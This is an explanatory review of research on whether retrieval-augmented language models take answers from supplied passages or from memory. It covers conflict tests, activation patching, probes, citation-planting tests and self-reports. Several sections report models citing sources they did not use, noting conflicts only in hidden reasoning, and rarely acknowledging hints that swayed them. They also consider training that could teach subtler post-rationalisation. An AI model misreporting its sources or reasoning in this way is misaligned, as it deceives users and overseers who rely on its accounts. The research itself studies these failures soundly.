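The woman's address book is a kind of standby, although she turns to it when it disagrees with her memory, not when her memory fails. A counterfactual theorist like Swain could accept the result of the conflict test as evidence of reliance. If the altered entry can override an opposing memory, the original entry would very likely have produced the date if the model had remembered nothing. For Swain, that is enough to make the entry a basis for the answer.

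A causal theorist would reply that this concerns what the entry would have done, not what it did. She might make an exception if the model compared the date it remembered with the one in the original entry and kept its answer because they matched, since the entry would then have helped sustain the answer without supplying it. But the conflict test doesn't show whether the model made that comparison when the dates agreed.

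Some evidence suggests that false passages change what models do. For *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) wrote false documents about psychology, economics and health, using questions that all five of their models could reliably answer. In multiple-choice tests, which also included older sets of false documents, the models pointed out the conflict in about a third of their responses. In more realistic tasks, the models objected much less often to true documents than to false ones.

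This doesn't settle the matter, because a model that checked every document against its memory in the same way would also object mainly to the false ones. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, examined the internals of models and found that conflicting passages gave the researchers a stronger way to steer a model's choice between passage and memory than agreeing passages did. This suggests that models process the two kinds of passage somewhat differently.

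Correct answers don't show that a model is using a passage if the passage agrees with what the model already knows. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise about what causes what and asked a yes-or-no question that followed from it. For example, they stated that heavy rain causes flooding and asked whether heavy rain damages infrastructure. The models were right at least 90% of the time when the premise agreed with what they knew, but when it contradicted their knowledge, they were right close to 50% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve.

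Memory therefore probably contributed much to the high scores with agreeing premises. The result also limits what we can infer from a high follow rate. Jeripity Venkata's models only had to repeat a name from the false sentence, whereas these models had to combine a false premise with other things they knew. A model might repeat a false date from a passage but fail to use it to work out someone's age.

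### Choosing the false fact

A plausible alteration better shows how a model treats ordinary passages, because the model is less likely to react to it as unusual. Luo and colleagues found that models pointed out nearly all of the least plausible false documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. If a model gives the altered date without comment, and the new date is as believable as the old one, the model is more likely to have handled the entry as usual.

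The model may still have detected the conflict without mentioning it. In the multiple-choice tests, the conflict often appeared in the reasoning of Gemini 3.5 Flash and two models with publicly available weights, but not in their explanations to the user. A tester who sees only the final answer would miss this.

For people who only want to know whether corrections will reach the answers, a conflict test closely resembles a real correction. Here too, the altered fact should be plausible, since real corrections usually are. The test should also use the system's own instructions, because instructions changed the results so much in Jeripity Venkata's experiments.

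### When the model keeps its answer

If the model is given the altered entry and still answers 24 June 1896, it may have ignored the entry, or it may have read the false date and rejected it. The largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested often warned that a source seemed to be wrong, so it had clearly read the values in those sources.

Luo and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. All five models were much more likely to keep their remembered answer when their responses mentioned the conflict. A model has to process a document's claim to dispute it. Some models also disputed the claim but still gave the document's answer, so detecting a conflict doesn't determine how a model will resolve it.

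Some of the false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's experiment were easy to reject. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another named the film director John Farrow as the director of the television series *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008, decades after he died. Llama kept its own answers to these questions, quite possibly because it had processed the sentences and rejected them as implausible.

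If a model rejects a false date in an altered passage, it might still have relied on the true date in the original. Suppose someone shows Miss Knowit a forged laboratory report that attributes the fingerprints in the Mansour case to a man who died a century ago. She will probably dismiss it and go on believing that Mansour is guilty. This doesn't mean that she ignored the genuine report, which gave her no reason for doubt.

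Testers can vary how plausible the false fact is to look for signs that a model considered a passage and rejected it. A model that ignores passages should keep its remembered answer equally often whether the false fact is plausible or absurd. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer from memory, but it kept its remembered answer 33.7% of the time when the false fact was plausible and 71.8% of the time when it was absurd. The content of the passages must therefore have affected many of its answers, including some in which it gave the answer it remembered.

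## Can the model's internal workings show where an answer came from?

Removing or altering a passage changes the model's input, which may also change how the model arrives at its answer. Researchers who have the model's weights can instead leave the passage unchanged and examine the model's internal calculations. Some change part of a calculation and see how the answer changes, if at all. Others train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal values to predict whether an answer comes from the passage or from what the model learned in training.

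Both approaches have revealed differences between reading and recall, but it is much less clear whether they can show which one happened when the passage and the model's memory agree.

### How information travels through a model

A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns a weight to that token and each one before it, then takes information from each in proportion to its weight. A feed-forward network works on each token separately and seems to be important for recalling facts from training. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the final token to calculate how likely each possible next token is.

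Suppose the model has been given the encyclopaedia entry on Mohammed Racim and is about to state his year of birth. If it is reading the year from the entry, an attention head may attend to "1896" there and copy it to the end of the text. If it is recalling the year from training, feed-forward layers may add it while the model processes Racim's name, and heads may then carry it to the end. Heads are involved either way, so researchers have to find out which ones affect the answer and what they carry.

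### Activation patching

With the Racim entry, activation patching could go like this:

1. Run the model with the original entry, which gives 1896, and save the output of every head.
2. Run it with an altered entry, which gives 1894.
3. Run it with the altered entry again, but replace one head's output with the value saved in step 1.
4. Measure how far the answer moves back towards 1896.

Let m be the log of the probability of 1896 divided by the probability of 1894, so that a positive m favours 1896. The normalised recovery score of the head is

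recovery = (m patched − m altered) / (m original − m altered)

A score of 0 means the patch has no effect, and 1 means it fully restores the original preference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that m is 4 with the original entry and −2 with the altered one. Patching head A raises m from −2 to 2.5, so head A scores 4.5/6 = 0.75. Patching head B raises it only to −1.7, so head B scores 0.3/6 = 0.05. Head A evidently carries most of the information about which year the entry gives.

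The score doesn't measure how much the answer depends on the entry, though. If the model learned 1896 well in training, altering the entry might lower m only from 4 to 3. Head A could still score 0.75, even though the model would output 1896 with either entry.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the altered run into the original, to see whether the answer changes. This test can miss heads that do the same job. If two heads carry the date and either is enough, replacing only one changes little, just as deleting only one of two identical passages does.

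### Separate circuits for reading and recall

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) used patching to look for circuits, sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They studied three models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and prepared two sets of altered passages.

To study reading, they replaced the answer in each passage with a similar one. One passage put the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle, for example, and the model gave the passage's answer. To study recall, they replaced the answer with something unrelated, such as a dash, so that the model fell back on its memory. In both cases they then copied values from a run about a different subject into the normal run, one component at a time, and held the other components at their normal values. Their score is simpler than normalised recovery:

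score = 1 − p(the model's original answer, after patching)

A high score therefore means the patch makes the answer unlikely. Unlike normalised recovery, this score has no baseline. If the model gave its answer with a probability of only 0.7 before the patch, a component that has no effect would still score 0.3.

For reading, patching four or five layers of attention heads, or about ten individual heads, was enough for an average score above 0.95. For recall, a high score required patching more than 15 layers of heads or more than 30 individual heads. Feed-forward layers also mattered more for recall than for reading, although one of them scored 0.9 for reading in Llama 3 8B. The components most important for reading overlapped very little with those most important for recall.

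Two further experiments support the distinction. When Basu and colleagues disabled the reading circuit, accuracy on three other sets of questions fell further than when they disabled randomly chosen components. They could also switch a model from recall to reading by strengthening attention to the replaced answer in the passage. The model then gave that answer to 92% of the questions it had been answering from memory. When they instead disabled the main feed-forward layers for recall, the figure was 68%.

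This is good evidence that models have partly separate circuits for reading and recall. But the passages used to study reading contradicted the model's memory, and those used to study recall contained no usable answer. When a passage agrees with the model's memory, for example by saying that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the reading circuit, the recall circuit or both could be producing the answer.

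### Why attention is not yet reliance

One head in the reading circuit attended sharply to the answer in the passage, so Basu and colleagues built a citation method on it. The method cites the sentence this head attends to most. It was better at finding the sentence containing the answer than several alternatives, including asking the model for a citation.

However, the head also attended strongly to the replaced answer in the passage when the model answered from memory. A citation based on this head would then point to text that the model had found but not used.

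An attention weight shows how much a head takes from a token, but not what it takes or how later layers use it. For example, a model may attend to a date only to compare it with the one it remembers. When Basu and colleagues took the sentence that the head had found and added it to the prompt, accuracy improved by up to 9%. The models had apparently located information that they weren't fully using.

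### Heads that suppress copying

An attention head's role can also be misleading when the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. Earlier researchers gave two older models, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, prompts that stated a falsehood, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then asked for the language. A few heads favoured the true answer. One research group called them factual recall heads and suggested that they work by suppressing false statements.

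Campregher, Chen and colleagues repeated these experiments in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025). When they multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 53% of the prompts instead of 4%. Changing random heads by a similar amount had little effect.

Campregher and colleagues then replaced the false statements with true ones. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should now make no difference, but strengthening them by the same amount reduced the share of correct answers to below 70% in both models. The researchers conclude that the heads suppress copying in general. This helps the model answer correctly when the copied answer would be false, but hurts when it would be true.

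The drop in true answers doesn't show whether the models had been copying them from the prompt or recalling them from memory, because a head that makes a word less likely can suppress it in either case. Such suppression could explain why the models lost answers even though they could answer all these questions without the statement, so memory alone should have been enough.

Even the successes under conflict involved less recall than the name "factual recall heads" suggests, because GPT-2 could have copied many of the answers from the question. In 62% of its prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, as in a question about who makes the Toyota Corolla. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others.

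The same head can also work differently for different kinds of facts. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the stated answer when the answer was a place and the remembered answer when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so researchers looking only at averages would probably have ignored it. A circuit found using questions about cities may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles Racim's date of birth.

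*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) found that a model's internal values for statements that agreed with its memory were clearly separate from those for statements that contradicted it. A probe can use this difference to detect whether a statement conflicts with the model's memory, but that doesn't show whether an answer came from the statement or from memory.

### Retrieval heads

Some attention heads specialise in finding relevant text in a long input. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for these retrieval heads by measuring how much attention each head directs from the words of a question to the answer in the text. For most of their experiments they kept the top 16 heads in each model; Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024.

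To test whether the models depend on these heads, the researchers disabled them and asked the models questions about texts of about 32,000 tokens. For comparison, they disabled the same number of random heads from the same layers.

| Model | Retrieval heads disabled | Score before | Score after | Median score after disabling random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
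| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |

Disabling 64 random heads also did a lot of damage, but disabling the retrieval heads clearly did more.

These heads work largely by matching words. When a word in the question also appeared in the text, Llama's retrieval heads directed 9% of that word's attention to the token right after the match, compared with 0.4% for other heads. They would therefore attend from Racim's name in the question to the text after his name in the entry.

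Ma and colleagues report that the heads miss evidence that shares no token with the question. They tested this with chains of statements in which one variable receives a value, a second variable copies the first, and so on. The heads found the statement containing the value mentioned in the question but not the later statements. Adding the missing statements to the text the heads had selected raised Llama's score on the longest inputs from 35.8 to 98.8, so Llama could follow the chain when it had all the statements.

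Exact matches aren't always necessary. On another test, where a question and its evidence are related in meaning but share no words, Llama scored 34.8 on inputs of about 8,000 tokens when given text selected by the heads, compared with 9.0 when given text selected by a standard word-matching search. The heads apparently also respond to some related meanings, but the later links of a chain may have nothing in common with the question.

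Activity in retrieval heads is therefore an unreliable sign of whether the model took its answer from the text. If Racim's date of birth appeared in a paragraph that didn't name him, the model might retrieve it through other heads. Monitoring only the 16 retrieval heads could miss this.

### Backup components

Disabling a component can also fail to reveal its role because another component takes over. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, planted an arbitrary fact in a long text, asked the model for it, and recorded which heads were active for each token of the answer. They counted a head as active if the token it attended to most was part of the planted fact and was also the token the model produced next.

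In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were active at a time, but 238 were active at least once. The active heads often changed from one token to the next. When Lin and colleagues disabled some of the active heads, others became active. These only partly made up for the loss, and accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time they had disabled 20 heads.

The idle heads are backups. If a researcher disables one head and the answer stays the same, that head may still have supplied the answer in the original run, with a backup taking over only once it was disabled.

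One remedy is to hold the rest of the model at its original values while changing one component, as Basu and colleagues did, so that idle backups stay idle. But this measures only the component's direct effect on the output, and a head may instead work by passing information to a later head. Researchers can trace such routes step by step, though this takes many more runs.

Lin and colleagues could safely treat their active heads as signs that the model was reading, because it couldn't have memorised an arbitrary planted fact. With the Racim entry, a head that attends to "1896" just before the model writes "1896" would also count as active, even if the model recalled the year from memory.

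### A probe for texts the model has seen

Patching requires many runs and a choice of what to change. A trained probe only has to read internal values, so it could in principle check every answer. Its results depend on the labels researchers use to train it.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, ran nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters with and without a passage in the input. For each of a selection of layers, they reduced the difference to one number:

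shift = (h with − h without) · v

Here h is the model's list of internal values at the last token, and v is the direction in which these differences vary most across passages. If models process familiar passages differently, the shifts should differ, so a simple classifier then used them to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data.

They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen training passage higher than a randomly chosen new one. Suppose two training passages score 0.9 and 0.4, and two new ones score 0.6 and 0.2. If each training passage is paired with each new one, the training passage scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

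The AUC for the shifts was between 0.71 and 0.95 across the nine models. Methods that use only the probability a model assigns to the passage's text reached 0.55 to 0.60 at best. A classifier that uses the model's internal values for the passage alone, without comparing two runs, is a fairer comparison. It averaged 0.76, against 0.84 for the shifts, but it did better than the shifts on both Llama models.

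Yu and colleagues' probe might be detecting the age of a text, because the dataset uses Wikipedia articles about older events as training passages and articles about more recent ones as new passages. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that a classifier can separate the two groups by their words alone, without using any language model. It identified 94.7% of the older passages while mislabelling 5% of the newer ones. A similar classifier reached an AUC of 0.91 on the dataset of books that Yu and colleagues used as a second test.

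Yu and colleagues repeated the test with training and new passages on similar topics, and three models still had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.92. But the two sets of passages could still differ in date. The labels are also doubtful, because the models may have trained on some of the "new" passages too. Das and colleagues describe the Wikipedia dataset as pairing articles from before 2017 with articles from 2023 onwards, so it suits models trained between those dates, but all nine of these models came out in 2024.

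On a third dataset, the three models tested in the study performed at chance, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues say the signal is hidden because the dataset's training passages and new passages come from different collections. This is a little puzzling, because such a difference would normally make two groups easier to tell apart. Another possible explanation is that the good results elsewhere partly reflected the dates of the texts. Das and colleagues report that some other methods for detecting training data fail once researchers remove differences in date.

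Yu and colleagues also tried to show that the layers they identified matter causally. They replaced the values at the last token with those from the run without the passage, but this had almost no effect, which they attribute to later layers recovering the information. Adding random noise to every token in whole blocks of layers lowered the probe's AUC, by 0.02 in one block of Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.41 in an early block of a Qwen model. But the drop measures damage to the probe, and doesn't show that the model used the same information to produce its output.

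Even a perfect version of this probe would detect only whether a passage was familiar to the model, not whether the model recalled its answer. A model can read a date in a passage that was also in its training data, as in Trinh and colleagues' experiment. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not certify which source governed any individual generation".

### A probe for the source of a name

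Brink and colleagues chose labels that fit the question much more closely. They wanted examples in which only one source could have supplied the answer and the sources did not conflict.

Suppose a passage about Algerian art mentions the brothers Mohammed and Omar Racim, and tests show that the model can name Mohammed without the passage but not Omar. The researchers create an example of recall by deleting Mohammed's name from the passage and having the model complete a sentence such as "The miniaturist born in 1896 is called". They create an example of reading by leaving Omar's name in, deleting some other name, and prompting the model for Omar's. They made about 24,000 to 27,000 such examples from Wikipedia for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

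Their main probe combines the layers and then applies a simple formula:

h = Σ αₗ hₗ

p(recall) = σ(w · h + b)

Here hₗ is the model's list of values in layer l as it produces the first token of its answer. The probe learns w, b and the layer weights αₗ, which add up to 1. The function σ turns the result into a probability.

On passages from new articles, this probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 on F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Reading the values at the end of the name and using a small neural network instead of the simple formula raised the score to as much as 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some of the probe's success but not most of it.

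The labels are sound if the tests of the model's knowledge are sound. Brink and colleagues used three prompts and counted a name as known if any of them produced it, so it is unlikely that the model had stored a name labeled "unknown". But their examples cover only two of the four possible situations.

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is in the passage | Either source could supply it | Labelled "reading" |
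| The answer isn't in the passage | Labelled "recall" | Neither source can supply it |

The two labelled situations differ in the source of the answer, but also in whether the model knows the name and whether the name is in the passage. The probe could be detecting any of these. Brink and colleagues ran several checks:

- *Known answers with an unrelated passage.* The probe classified 92% as recall, so it doesn't simply detect that there is a passage.
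- *Known answers with a passage that gives the answer.* The probe classified 87.1% as reading, so it doesn't simply detect that the model knows the answer.
- *An unrelated passage that happens to contain the answer.* The probe's score fell to 0.72, and that of the neural network to 0.54, close to chance. Both evidently respond in part to the presence of the answer in the text.

The probe also did fairly well on prompts that contradict the model's memory, which its training had not covered. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) had trained an earlier probe on such prompts, labelling each answer by the source it followed. Brink and colleagues' probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 on them, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the earlier one. In these prompts, the model's memory always contains the true answer and the passage always gives a false one, so neither fact can explain the result.

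The remaining alternative is that the probe might detect only whether the word the model is about to produce appears in the passage. When passage and memory conflict, the word appears there only if the answer follows the passage, so detecting this would predict the labels perfectly. When they agree, the word appears there whichever source the model uses. The best test of this explanation is the set of unrelated passages that contain the answer, where the simple probe did better than chance. It therefore seems to detect something more, but much less reliably than its score of 0.92 suggests.

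Some errors on that test may not be errors. If a passage about something else mentions Omar Racim, seeing his name could prompt the model to give it as the answer, and "reading" would then be partly right. Brink and colleagues also didn't verify that the passages were irrelevant in meaning.

The second check in the list is the most relevant to retrieval-augmented generation because it covers cases where the passage and the model's memory agree. The probe classified 87.1% of these cases as reading, which fits Abbas and colleagues' finding that a model usually followed altered passages even when it could have answered from memory. But nobody knows which source the models used in these cases, so the figure can't be checked. The models may read nearly nine times in ten, or the probe may be counting some recalled answers as read because the passage also contains them.

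### What ground truth would require

To validate a probe for agreement, researchers need examples in which they know the source even though the passage and memory hold the same answer. Yu and colleagues call for experiments that force a model to use one source or the other. A possible design builds on the invented facts that Zhong and colleagues used:

1. Invent a large number of painters and give each one a date of birth.
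2. Fine-tune two copies of a model on texts about all of them. Choose half the painters at random, and teach their dates to the first copy only. Teach the other half's dates to the second copy only.
3. Give both copies a passage that states a painter's date, and ask for it. The copy that never learned the date must read it.
4. Give the same passage to the copy that learned the date, but block every later token from attending to the date in the passage. A correct answer must now come from memory.

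The two answers have the same question, passage and wording, but they come from different, known sources. Random assignment keeps a text's age or topic from predicting its label, and every painter's name is familiar to both copies. If a probe can still distinguish reading from recall, it can't be relying on whether the passage contains the answer.

The probe might still detect that one copy has learned the date, or that the researchers have blocked some attention. To check for the first problem, they could give the copy that learned the date a passage with a different date. For the second, they could block attention to an irrelevant number in other runs and see whether the probe's output changes.

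Researchers could also compare these forced runs with an ordinary run, in which neither source is blocked. If the heads that carried the date during forced reading are active again, researchers could replace only those heads' outputs with the ones they produce on a passage giving another date, and hold the rest of the model at its original values. If the model's preference for the original date then weakens, the date in the passage was contributing to the answer on that run, even if memory would have been enough. A similar test on the components that carried the date during forced recall could show whether memory was contributing too.

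This comes close to testing for an actual cause in McCain's sense, because it changes what a source contributes without starting a process that was idle. But it is laborious and requires access to the model's weights. A probe validated this way could use little enough computation for everyday use, but Brink and colleagues note that each model needs its own probe, and that retraining the model may require retraining the probe.

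## Do citations and self-reports show what the model used?

Tests of a model's internal values require access to its weights, which few users have. But users often have the model's own account of its sources, in the form of citations, written reasoning, or replies to questions about where an answer came from.

A citation can serve as a proxy for a model's belief about what its answer was based on. In choice blindness experiments, people often misreported the reasons for their choices, and a model's citations could similarly be wrong about what it used.

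Wallat and colleagues tested a model that writes its citations along with its answer, because citations that a separate search adds afterward can't be self-reports.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues were looking for post-rationalisation. They suspected that a model that has answered from memory finds a passage to cite by matching words. Applied to the Racim example, their test would go like this:

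1. Give the model several passages, including Mohammed Racim's encyclopaedia entry and an article on the port of Algiers. It answers that he was born on 24 June 1896 and cites the entry.
2. Copy the words "24 June 1896" from the answer to the end of the article on the port.
3. Ask the question again, with the entry still in the input.
4. See whether the model now cites the article on the port for the date.

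The article still doesn't mention Racim, so it doesn't support the answer. If the model cites it anyway, the planted words are presumably the reason.

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. The model answered questions from real users, with five Wikipedia passages in its input. The planted phrases were usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

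These percentages cover only the 63–70% of cases where the new answer repeated the planted phrase. For random passages, the model cited the altered passage in 116 of these 936 cases, or about 9% of all 1,344. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited the altered passage alongside the original one rather than in its place.

### A control without planted words

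A model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore added a control, in which the model gets the same passages without the planted words, and subtracted the result:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

Khan and Bhuyan first tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model than Command R+. Their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original citation to cite the altered passage. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

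If the words were planted in a relevant but uncited passage, removing them restores the original input. With randomness switched off, the model then gives its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that sentence, so the control rate is 0 and the raw rate needs no correction. For random passages, the control rate was 0.2%, so the correction is tiny.

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. If researchers count a citation anywhere in the answer, the control rate is 100%, because they chose passages that the model had cited. The attributable rates on four sets of questions were therefore negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points, although the raw rates of 79–90% seem to show widespread post-rationalisation.

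If only citations for the sentence that supplied the words are counted, the control rate is instead close to 0 and the attributable rates are 11–20 points, though only one of the four sets had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

Wallat and colleagues got their figure of 55% from passages like these, and they ran no control. They describe looking for citations of the planted phrase itself, so the control rate might have been low, but we can't tell how much of the 55% the planted words caused.

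Khan and Bhuyan also object to counting only answers that repeat the planted words, because repeating them doesn't show that the planting had an effect. The model had chosen those words in the first place, so 60–74% of the answers contained them even with nothing planted.

The attributable rates for relevant but uncited passages were 14.0% on Natural Questions (the set that Wallat and colleagues used), 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three sets use Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains its lower rate.

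Command R+ scored 57% and Qwen only 14.0% on similar questions, but the models differ, and so do the rules for counting. Qwen's rate may also be lower because each sentence could have only one citation, so the altered passage had to displace the original one. A missing control probably doesn't explain the gap, because the control rate for these passages should be about 0.

### What a moved citation shows

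The model named Heath Ledger both before and after the planting. The citation moved, but this doesn't show where the name came from. The model may have read it in the article about Ledger both times and then chosen a citation by matching words. Similarly, a historian who takes a date from a book and later searches for the date to find the page number could easily cite the wrong page.

A model that answers from memory could also pass the test if it recalls Racim's date of birth, checks what each passage means, and cites the entry because the entry supports the date. Planting the date in the article on the port wouldn't make it cite that article. This model would still be post-rationalising, while the one that read about Ledger may only have cited carelessly.

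The planting may also change how the model produces its answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes it doesn't. If the model copies "24 June 1896" from the altered article on the second run, its citation correctly identifies the source, even though the article doesn't support the answer. Khan and Bhuyan write that their model cited "a source it did not use", but their test can't establish this.

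They acknowledge another interpretation. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the planted words, so citing it might count as following instructions. They haven't checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

The test does show that a few shared words can lead a model to cite a passage that doesn't support its statement. This also makes the original citations weaker evidence of what the model used. If a model cites by matching words, it will cite Racim's entry for his date of birth whether it read the date there or recalled it.

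Abbas and colleagues found something similar without planting anything. In their four largest models, when an answer followed the altered value in the passages, the cited passage contained that value in 86–99.5% of cases. But these models cited about as often when answering from memory, so the presence of a citation was little help in telling whether an answer came from the passages or from memory.

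Removal tests suggest that citations carry some information about which evidence affected the answer. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) tested five small models that answer questions about videos and cite parts of the picture. Blacking out the cited parts changed 9.7% of correct answers, compared with 4.5% for a random control. In *OmniTrace* (2026), hiding the parts of a document chosen by an attribution method had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the same number of parts cited by the model. The ratio was 3.1 for audio, and there was no difference for video. Some citations had nothing to do with the evidence, as 32 of the 120 responses about audio that included a time span repeated the example span from the instructions.

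### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to find the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that control citing. They gave the model one short document with each question. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the document either said that Kampala is the capital or stated a similar fact about something else. They then measured whether the model preferred to follow its answer with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or with a full stop.

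An early layer seems to mark the name "Uganda" in the relevant document, and the model then carries this signal to the same name in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, copying the internal values at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. Many components in the middle layers also contribute. Disrupting one attention head there removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, though restoring a single head typically brought back only 10–30%.

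Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited the document. One would expect that state to be crucial if the model cited the document because it had used it for the answer. They suggest that a name-matching process, running alongside the production of the answer, may determine whether the model cites.

Van Dort and Heuss also found that making the components that promote citing 20% stronger restored over 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct. This supports the idea that citing and answering are separate processes, but the two may overlap. When they strengthened the same components on harder questions with several documents, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%. They didn't trace how the model produces its answers, which would be needed to measure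 the overlap.

The choice of documents may exaggerate the role of names. The irrelevant document lacked both the answer and the name in the question, so patching between the two runs was likely to pick out components that respond to the name. A useful further test would be to give the model a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model cites that document for "Kampala", a matching name is enough for a citation.

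Korcz requires that a belief and the reason for it both help cause the meta-belief that connects them, which is why Ezekiel's opinion of his faith doesn't count. If van Dort and Heuss are right, Llama's citations largely fail the equivalent requirement, because they depend on how well the document matches the question and seem to depend little on the answer.

Planting the answer's words in a passage reveals a different failure. The model cites the passage because of those words, even though nothing in it supports the answer.

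### Do rewards for correct answers improve citations?

Developers now train many search agents, models that choose their own search queries, by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A program compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely. This might teach an agent to rely more on evidence, and perhaps to cite it better.

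Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three such agents trained from it. The table shows how often each model cited a relevant passage for a sentence only after the researchers planted words in that passage.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
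| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was clearly better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was worse. This is unsurprising, because an agent that gives the right answer but cites the wrong passage still receives the full reward for its answer.

The comparison could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so a fall from the original model's 14% on Natural Questions to 10% could have gone unnoticed. Khan and Bhuyan also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so that every model had the same evidence. This may have put the agents at a disadvantage. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, possibly because it would normally have searched again.

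Some developers reward citations directly. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that rewards for answers alone fail to penalise shortcuts and invented claims, and adds rewards that take citations into account. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a language model judges whether the cited text supports each claim fully, partially or not at all, and gives a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. A model can earn this reward by recalling an answer and finding a passage that agrees. Such training should make citations more useful for checking answers, but it could also teach models to post-rationalise more carefully.

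Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training, penalizing the model whenever its citation moves to the passage with the planted words. This would discourage crude word matching. But the model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage, while still citing sources for answers it had recalled.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

A user can also ask the model whether an answer came from the document or from memory. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) calls the reply a source report and examines what the model bases it on. The model might have no record of how it produced the answer and only check whether the answer matches its memory. Such a report would be useless when the document and memory agree, because the answer would match memory even if it had come from the document.

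The study also found that changing certain internal values stored for the question and answer could change the model's report. These changes could also affect which source supplied the answer, even when the instructions favoured the other source. Reports may therefore draw on something connected to the choice of source, but this doesn't show that they are accurate.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested how accurately newer models report what influenced their answers, using suggested answers instead of documents. When a suggestion had influenced the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged it in 10% of cases, GPT-6.1-sol in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 55%. But GPT-5.5 also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. If both kinds of case were equally common, GPT-5.5's reports would be right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

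In the most relevant cases, where the answer agreed with the suggestion, the frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, while smaller models trained specially for the task scored between 0.69 and 0.75. Training can evidently improve self-reports. However, models may be more willing to credit a document than a suggestion, since developers often tell them to cite documents.

### Does written reasoning name the evidence?

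Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models with up to 685 billion parameters. Their acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low figures in the earlier study don't hold for all models.

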